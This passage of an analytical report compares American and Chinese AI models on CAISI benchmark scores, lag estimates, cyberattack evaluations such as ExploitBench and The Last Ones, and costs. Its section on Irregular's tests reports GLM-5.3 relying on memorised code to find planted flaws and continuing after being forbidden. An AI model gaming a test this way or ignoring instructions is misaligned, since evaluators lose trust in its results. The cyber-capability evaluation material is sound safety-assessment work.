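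Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6. On the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, it scored 75%, compared with 87% for Opus 4.8, so in this case Z.ai's claim looks too high on both kinds of test.

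Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, none tested cyber ability, and the mathematics was limited. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, early results put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

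Developers have commercial reasons to score highly on well-known tests. *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter Interconnects, noted that scores on popular indexes directly affect Z.ai's share price. It also said that subtle tuning for benchmarks is standard practice at many AI companies, and that some buy training data for the tests where they are behind. This is a reason to prefer independent scores for American models too.

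### How far the eight-month figure depends on method

The statistical error in V4 Pro's score is a small part of the uncertainty about the lag. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. If V4 Pro and GPT-5 are about equal, American models gained around 460 points in that time, or 54 a month. At that rate, the ±28-point error in V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks either way. The choice of benchmarks can shift the estimated lag by months, as DeepSeek's figures show, and CAISI's error bars don't account for that choice.

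The result also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test that CAISI listed for abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as all the mathematics tests together. How much abstract puzzles should count depends on the purpose. A company that wants a programming assistant might ignore them, while someone forecasting how well models will handle unfamiliar problems might give them even more weight. CAISI said how it had set the weights, but it has not published the task-by-task results that outsiders would need to repeat the calculation with different weights.

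Some of CAISI's choices probably understate the American lead. Its mathematics tests consist of high-school competition problems, and all four models in the V4 Pro table scored at least 90% on them. With scores that high, one or two problems decide the ranking, and a much stronger model can't score much higher. V4 Pro's apparent parity in mathematics may only mean that the tests were too easy. Kimi K3's poor result on FrontierMath is consistent with this, although Kimi K3 is a different Chinese model.

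Another difficulty is that CAISI puts all abilities on one scale. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4 Pro, which implies that it has better odds on every task. But V4 Pro did better in mathematics and worse in software, cyber and abstract reasoning. Its lag behind American models therefore differs by field, and the eight-month figure is an average of several lags. The lag also varies for GLM-5.2, whose overall ability CAISI matched to a model from December 2025 but whose cyber ability it matched to one from February 2026.

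CAISI's version of IRT also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI said it chose this version because it was simple and predicted results well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but estimates both how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates models.

The two indexes rank the American models in the same order but space them differently. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5.4 mini scores 148.7, Opus 4.6 scores 155.3 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. That puts Opus 4.6 more than two-thirds of the way from the weakest to the strongest, compared with about halfway on CAISI's scale. A Chinese model could therefore appear closer to the strongest American model on one index than on the other, even if its rank were the same on both.

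A model's release date doesn't show exactly when its developer reached that level of capability. CAISI's V4 Pro chart included only publicly released models, though its later GLM-5.2 report includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to scaling01. Chinese developers also have models in preparation, so the lag between public releases could be longer or shorter than the lag between the companies' best internal models.

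CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier, in December 2025. This appeared to narrow the gap, but GLM-5.2's scores were only a small advance on V4 Pro's. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5% on PortBench, against 43.8 ± 5.4% for V4 Pro, and 75.3 ± 2.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 73.6 ± 2.8%. (These margins are standard errors, which are about half as wide as 95% intervals.) The two models were also within about two points of each other on every science and mathematics test. The clearest gain was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

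The apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six may be partly due to the change in benchmarks, since CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and gave no V4 Pro score for its replacement, ExploitBench. To find out how much, CAISI would have to calculate both models' lags with the same tests.

### Independent estimates

Other analysts also found in 2026 that Chinese models trailed American ones, but most put the lag below eight months. Epoch AI has compared the two countries' best models since 2023. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the same index to compare open-weight with closed-weight models. That comparison is slightly different, but several of the strongest open-weight models in their data were Chinese. After the release of Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated its lag on two indexes, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it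 from a range of evidence.

| Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open- and closed-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
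| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 from trend lines |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 from trend lines |
| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and closed-weight models | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The two scaling01 estimates are for the same model in the same month, but one is more than three times the other. The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 considers it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. The Epoch index is broader, but K3's score on it was preliminary when scaling01 made the estimate.

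The estimated lag also depends on how an analyst converts scores into dates. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was just above GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, and just below Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, so an analyst could defend either figure as the lag. K2.6's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is above GPT-5.5's central estimate.

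The four-month average for open-weight models has the same problem. Edwards and Emberson estimate the average gap at 8 index points. Epoch AI separately found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Progress comes in jumps when companies release new models, so a count of months between releases can differ from an estimate based on a smooth trend.

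All these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. Estimating when Chinese models will match today's best American model is harder because it requires a forecast. Using the Epoch index, scaling01 calculated that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. This estimate assumes that the recent trend continues, and scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's version of the index.

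The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier for models without reasoning rose by only 6 points a year. Seven months of progress is 3.5 points at that pace and about 8 at the pace of reasoning models. This supports thezvi's remark that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but "the months are denser now".

Gaps expressed as percentages can give a very different impression from lags measured in months. In April 2026, shortly before CAISI reported a lag of eight months, Caixin Global (2026) summarised a Stanford University report that found the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China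 Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October.

These percentages don't contradict a lag of several months. On SMT 2025, V4 Pro's score was 3% below GPT-5.5's, and on PortBench it was 44% below. An index made up mostly of tests like SMT 2025 will show near parity even if the leading models differ greatly on harder work. A percentage gap is useful for following one index over time, but converting it into months requires knowing how quickly scores on that index rise.

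Analysts disagree about whether the gap is closing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's V4 Pro chart as showing that open-weight models were falling further behind. In scaling01's projections, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never catch up on the Epoch index. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (November 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls tightened and American companies cracked down on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). CAISI has published no estimate of a Chinese model's general ability since GLM-5.2, so its figures don't show what has happened since June.

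## Measuring the ability to carry out cyberattacks

By the summer of 2026, CAISI was concentrating on the gap between American and Chinese models in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. American models had improved quickly at this. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two models brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, a sign that more than one company could produce such models.

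Fasano and colleagues report that the selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This limited release gave defenders a head start over attackers, which ends when a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The lag in cyber ability is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have to prepare.

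### Puzzles, browser flaws and a simulated company

CAISI and UK AISI have relied mainly on three tests.

CTF-Archive is a public set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, which CAISI took from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. As in Cybench, the goal is to break into a system and find a hidden string. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. The puzzles cover many separate hacking skills, but each has a solution built in by its designer, and the model doesn't have to choose a target or work its way through a network. Because the puzzles are public, some of the solutions may also have been in the model's training data.

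ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. All the flaws date from after 2023. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Software then runs the attack and checks which of 16 milestones it reached. The lowest are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the program run any code they like. CAISI reports the percentage of milestones that a model reached across all 41 tasks. A model that reached five of the 16 on every task would score 31% without completing an attack.

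Because the patch shows where the flaw is, ExploitBench does not measure whether a model can find it. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japanese AISI), which used the benchmark in October 2026, pointed out further limits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The test runs V8 on its own, without a real browser's other defences, so taking control of V8 does not amount to taking control of someone's computer. The flaws are public, so a model may have been trained on analyses of them or even working attacks. The scoring software confirms that an attack worked but not which flaw it used.

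The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. It has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest alone, using at most 100 million tokens. It is scored on the number of steps it completes. This is the closest of the three tests to a real intrusion because the model has to carry out a long plan in which each stage depends on earlier ones.

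The test is still much easier than attacking a well-run company. Nobody defends the network, it has no security tools to get past, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. The designers also made sure that the test could be completed. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model could attack a small, neglected network than that it could attack a bank's.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

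In July 2026, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had similar cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Newer American models were well ahead. The figures below are percentages with standard errors.

| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
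| Mythos Preview | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 did best on the puzzles and Mythos Preview did best on the browser flaws. GLM-5.2 was proportionally further behind on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview scored almost 2.7 times as high.

CAISI based the match with Opus 4.6 on a combined score, which it calculated from these tests and older ones using item response theory. On CTF-Archive alone, Opus 4.6 had scored 46% in CAISI's May figures, about 7 percentage points more than GLM-5.2. But UK AISI also found, using its own tasks, that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short exercises in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. Only eight of the exercises were at the expert level, so the test provides the least evidence about the most dangerous skills.

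GLM-5.2 did less well on The Last Ones. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, outperformed that model on both tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran on K3. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 completed the whole simulation in one of its ten runs, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

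The models differed most in completed attacks. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. K3's score of 32% therefore came entirely from partial progress.

By the usual standards of statistics, K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7 to 9%, even though it scored 0 out of 41. If a model succeeds on a proportion p of tasks like these, the chance that it fails all 41 is (1 − p)^41, which is 5% when p is 7% and 2.5% when p is 8.6%. Even a 5% success rate could be useful to a criminal who can try many flaws. But the result is incompatible with a rate near the American models' 49%. These estimates apply only to flaws like the 41 in the benchmark, which come from one program, and K3 might do better or worse against other software.

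Ten runs of The Last Ones support a much weaker conclusion. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%, and six in ten with one between 26% and 88%, so the ranges overlap. If two models were equally reliable, the chance of a difference at least as large as that between one and seven successes would be 2% by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. For one and six successes, it would be 6%. K3 is probably less reliable than the best American model, but the runs do not show by how much.

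The average number of steps is more informative because it also reflects how far the unsuccessful runs got. K3 completed all 32 steps in one run and averaged 17 across all ten, so its other nine runs averaged about 15. Most of its runs ended less than halfway through.

One success shows that K3 can complete such an attack, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once someone had given it access. If K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real network, though, the early failures might alert someone, a risk that The Last Ones leaves out.

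### Two scores for the same model

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on K3. The scores most likely differ because CAISI averaged several attempts in its own report, while the joint report counted only the best one.

When CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September, it gave the model three attempts at each task and kept the best result, 日本時事新聞 reported. The margins of error in the GLM-5.2 report suggest that CAISI gave that model three attempts too. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of observations. One attempt at each task would give 41 × 16 = 656 observations and a standard error of 1.6 points for a score of 21.4%. Three attempts would give 1,968 observations and a standard error of 0.9 points, the figure CAISI published. The same number of observations also reproduces CAISI's margins for the three American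 models.

The rise from 21.4% to 24% is consistent with a change from reporting the average of three attempts to reporting the best, since the best can't be lower than the average. Japanese AISI's result also fits, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.0% with one attempt per task, almost the same as CAISI's apparent average.

This explanation is an inference, and chance may account for part of the difference. CAISI's published margins of error are too narrow because its formula treats the 16 signs of progress in a task as independent, although a model that cannot get past an early stage will usually miss all the later ones.

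### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. The company promoted this as a skill for defenders, and its co-founder Tang Jie described the model as "ready for cyber defense" in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

In its assessment of 17 September 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI published an ExploitBench score equivalent to about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%. Other testers got somewhat lower scores for GLM-5.3, but once they had the settings right, all of them found that it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

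| Tester | Attempts per task | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | Probably the average of three | 21.4% | – | – |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Probably the best of three | 24% | 32% | – |
| Z.ai, August | – | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| CAISI, September | Best of three | – | – | 61% |
| Japanese AISI, first run | One | 17.5% | – | 3.8% |
| Japanese AISI, corrected settings | One | 21.0% | – | 52.1% |

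Japanese AISI's two scores for GLM-5.3 differ by a factor of almost 14, although the model and the tasks were the same. GLM-5.3 did far worse than its predecessor in the first run, so the testers checked the records and found that the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They then changed three settings at once, so that the software explicitly switched on the reasoning mode, kept the reasoning it received, and sent it back to the model at later steps. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the software scored at least one submission on every task.

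If Japan's AISI had published its first result, readers would have thought Z.ai's new model was almost harmless. The institute concluded that failure under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks an ability, because attackers can change the conditions. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended setting for preserving reasoning when it tested GLM-5.2, so it is less likely to have underestimated the model in this way.

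GLM-5.3 also got further on individual tasks. In Japanese AISI's corrected run, it reached the most serious level of attack on eight tasks, and on seven of them it achieved arbitrary code execution. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one task and GLM-5.2 on none. The comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8, since the testers reran only the two Chinese models with the new settings. Opus 4.8 scored 32.6% in their test and had scored 38.1% in CAISI's, but GLM-5.3's score is well above both.

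By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the strongest American models in finding flaws but not in turning them into working attacks. The table on its *GLM-5.3* page shows the model narrowly beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Both American models beat it on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, with scores above 76%. On ExploitGym, another benchmark for building attacks, GLM-5.3 built 130 within six hours, against 247 and 293 for the American models.

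#### Longer attacks and memorised code

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company's 13 scenarios, which are based on real incidents and require a model to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. A single success shows what the model can do on a good run, but an attacker who needed to succeed the first time would care more about how often it failed.

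Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about high scores on known software. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised in training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one and see what has changed. In some of those runs, though, the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made, so it would not necessarily have failed without it. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the researchers forbade it to.

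Irregular had also seen closed-weight models use memorised code, so the problem is not specific to Chinese models. CAISI adopted offline testing to prevent cheating, but this can't solve the whole problem, because a model without internet access still has what it learned in training. Memorisation could also affect ExploitBench results, since the vulnerabilities it uses and their fixes were public before Z.ai trained GLM-5.3.

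An experiment by Epoch AI helps to answer that doubt. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that GLM-5.3 reliably built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, after Mozilla published the security fixes but before users received them. Because the fixes were new, the model is less likely to have relied on memory. The attacks also worked on a browser people use, while ExploitBench runs V8 by itself. As in ExploitBench, the model started from a published fix, so the experiment is not evidence that it can discover unknown flaws.

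#### Anthropic's study

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their own analysis 12 days after CAISI's. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks without human help. They argued that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its study contrasts Z.ai's weak safeguards with Claude's stronger ones. OpenAI has a similar interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills three days after GLM-5.3's launch.

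There is little reason to doubt the finding about capability, because Japanese AISI and Epoch AI found much the same and Z.ai had advertised it. Anthropic's interest matters more for the judgement that the release was dangerous on balance. Whether it was depends on how many attackers and defenders will use the model and which group will benefit sooner, and ExploitBench scores don't measure these things.

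### The lag in cyber ability

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed-weight ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. It had earlier estimated a lag of six to ten months, based on internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of the new range come mostly from different kinds of task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short exercises, where it matched Opus 4.6, and almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, where it matched Opus 4.5. UK AISI considered the result on The Last Ones weaker evidence because its tests included far fewer simulated networks than short exercises.

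The range is too optimistic for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the short exercises it was five months behind, level with Opus 4.5. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking even when new, so V4 Pro must have been more than seven months behind on long attacks. However, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thought its tests slightly underestimated them.

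In cyber, as in general ability, a model can be only a few months behind and still score much lower than the leading model. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it was four months behind on UK AISI's short exercises, yet Mythos Preview, already two months old, scored far higher on both of CAISI's cyber benchmarks. The models GLM-5.2 matched, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, came out before the jump in April. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat that jump.

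K3 failed to complete a single attack on ExploitBench in July. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched four weeks after K3, scored 52% in Japanese AISI's test and 54% in Z.ai's own. Both scores are above the 41% that CAISI gave GPT-5.5 and slightly below Mythos Preview's 57%. (CAISI's own score of 61% for GLM-5.3 is not comparable with these because it counts the best of three attempts.) Both American models date from April and GLM-5.3 from August, so GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in building attacks on browser flaws.

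This is at the short end of UK AISI's range but not clearly below it. The lag was about six months, counted from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

The lag is probably longer for attacks with many stages. Irregular said GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it first saw in closed-weight models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. It did not say the two models were equally capable, so eight months is only a rough guide. GLM-5.3 would need to attempt The Last Ones under the same conditions as GLM-5.2 and K3 to show whether Chinese developers have caught up as quickly on attacks with many stages as on building individual attacks.

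## Comparing cost and counting users

Many jobs do not need the most capable model, so a business may accept one that is several months behind if it costs less. In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee listed low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance among the reasons American companies adopt Chinese models. CAISI has compared costs twice. It found DeepSeek's best model more expensive in 2025, but the company's newer model usually cheaper in 2026.

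### Price per token and price per task

Developers charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies widely between models. Models that reason at length before answering can write orders of magnitude more tokens than those that do not, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026).

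A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on software that sends each request to the cheapest suitable model, compared Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Qwen cost 29% more per query, even though its input price is the same and its output price is lower. One likely reason is that Qwen's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produced about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's from the same prompt.

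Cost also rises steeply with quality. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, scoring about 88% cost under $3 for all 150 answers, and scoring about 95% cost about $8. Reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, cost another $20. Comparing the prices of a weak model and a strong one therefore does little to show which is better value.

For its 2026 comparison, CAISI chose an American model of similar ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran both on the same benchmarks and calculated each model's average cost on the tasks that both solved. This way, a model does not look expensive just because it solved hard tasks that the other failed.

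CAISI's method leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay for. V4 Pro and its American counterpart each solved about 32% of the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, so most of the attempts did not count towards the cost. Suppose a model spends $0.50 on a puzzle it solves and $1 on one it fails, because it keeps trying until its budget runs out. At a 32% success rate, it fails about twice for every success, so each solved puzzle costs about $2.60, but CAISI's method would give $0.50. The method also leaves out any difference in cost between a model that gives up early on puzzles it fails and one that uses its whole budget.

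### The 2025 finding

NIST announced in September 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. The announcement did not name the American model, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) and Ticong identified it as GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.

Hartford objected that CAISI had accused DeepSeek's models of costing more per token without providing a methodology. But NIST's claim was about the cost of doing the tasks, which can be higher even when the price per token is lower. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that CAISI had explained in its full report why it compared V3.1 with a smaller American model, and acknowledged the comparison's limits. CAISI is not known to have replied to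 Hartford.

Comparing V3.1 with GPT-5-mini is reasonable for a buyer who wants results as good as V3.1's at the lowest price. But one cheaper model does not justify NIST's broader statement that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". GPT-5-mini was also not one of the models that gave the United States its lead in software engineering and cyber. A reader could easily have missed this and concluded that a single American model was both much better and much cheaper.

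The cost difference can be far larger than 35%, depending on which American model is used. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) priced agents that answer questions about data, using list prices from October 2026. A run cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the $0.055 it cost with a Chinese GLM model. The models were not matched for ability, so the ratio does not measure value for money, but it helps explain why Chinese models have a reputation for being cheap.

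### The reversal in 2026

To choose a reference model for V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI gave no overall average, so the result cannot be compared directly with the 35% from 2025.

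CAISI chose the model by price per token. This is a weakness because the rule would have excluded an American model with a higher price but shorter answers, even if it cost less per task. CAISI also left out ARC-AGI-2, and it left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle partial scores. PortBench's absence matters because it consists of long programming jobs, for which businesses may pay a lot.

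The listed prices show why the result varied by task. Cached input is text stored from earlier steps, such as the conversation so far. The GPT-5-mini prices come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page.

| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $0.025 | $2.00 |

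V4 Pro is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for output and cached input but more than twice as expensive for new input. A hypothetical agent that reads 2 million cached tokens and no new input, then writes 50,000 tokens, would therefore cost less to run on V4 Pro if both models used the same number of tokens.

| Part of the bill | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million cached input tokens | $0.029 | $0.150 |
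| 50,000 output tokens | $0.174 | $0.225 |
| 200,000 new input tokens | $0.348 | $0.150 |
| **Total with 200,000 new tokens** | **$0.55** | **$0.53** |
| **Total with only 20,000 new tokens** | **$0.24** | **$0.39** |

V4 Pro is slightly more expensive when the agent reads a lot of new material, but 39% cheaper when it mostly rereads old material. The two cost the same at about 174,000 new tokens, when 92% of the input comes from the cache.

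Real programming agents may reread even more. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) recorded 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and found that 96.3% of the input came from the cache. At that rate, the agent in the example would read about 77,000 new tokens, and V4 Pro would cost $0.34 against $0.43. Smékal cautioned that such figures do not carry over directly to other models or hosting arrangements.

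Caching matters less on the other five benchmarks, which consist of short science and mathematics questions, because output makes up most of the cost. V4 Pro's output price is 23% lower than GPT-5.4 mini's, so V4 Pro would be about 23% cheaper if both models wrote equally long answers. To cost 41% more on one of these tests, it would have to write about 1.8 times as much as GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI ran both models at very high reasoning effort, and many customers would choose a lower setting. In Smékal's runs, the average cost rose from $0.12 at low effort to $0.56 at maximum effort, although Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time across all its runs. CAISI's comparison is therefore a poor guide to what routine work would cost.

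The reversal is also partly due to OpenAI's higher prices. GPT-5.4 mini costs three times as much as GPT-5-mini for input and 2.25 times as much for output. At the older model's prices, the agent with 20,000 new tokens would cost about $0.16, less than V4 Pro's $0.24. However, GPT-5-mini may not be good enough for the same work, in which case CAISI's rules would have excluded it.

CAISI has published no cost comparison since May 2026, and its full-length GLM-5.2 report has no section on cost.

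#### Self-hosting

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers but calculated the cost from DeepSeek's prices. An American company that does not want to send data to China cannot buy at those prices. It has to pay another provider or host the model itself, which means paying for computers and staff instead of tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* notes that the same model can have very different costs in the cloud and on a company's own machines.

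Self-hosting saves money mainly when the servers are busy. Suppose, again for illustration, a server costs $40 an hour and can complete 400 of the tasks in the example above in that time. Each task then costs $0.10, less than half of V4 Pro's lowest total in the example. At 40 tasks an hour, each costs $1. A company can also save money by training a small open-weight model for one narrow job instead of paying for a large one. CAISI's comparison leaves out both kinds of saving, and neither is possible with GPT-5.4 mini because OpenAI has not released its weights.

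Low prices may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with state support, and that new licences required some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it, but might have to pay more for its successor.

### What download counts measure

In September 2025, NIST also announced that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. It attributed the wider adoption of Chinese models to the release of R1 in January. The announcement gave no totals, so the large percentage could partly reflect a small starting number.

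CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own, and under 5% as many as gpt-oss, an American model. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. A hosting company can download a model once and serve millions of people, while an automated system may download the same files every time it starts. Many more people can run a small model than a very large one such as Kimi K2 Thinking. Users of large models are more likely to go through a hosting service, where their requests do not appear in the download count.

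CAISI had some evidence of hosted use. Ticong reported that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison received in its first month. But OpenRouter's figures leave out other ways of using these models, including DeepSeek's own app.

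Download counts also don't capture the use of models that companies have adapted and renamed. Cursor, a popular American programming tool, offers a model called Composer 2. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the original, according to the House report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Composer 2's users were using a modified Chinese model without having to download it.

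Hartford also objected that CAISI counted local downloads while warning of risks to national security, even though a model running on someone's own computer sends nothing to China. This is a fair point about data privacy, but it does not apply to risks that come with the model's weights, such as a tendency to follow an attacker's instructions.

### Better evidence from 2026

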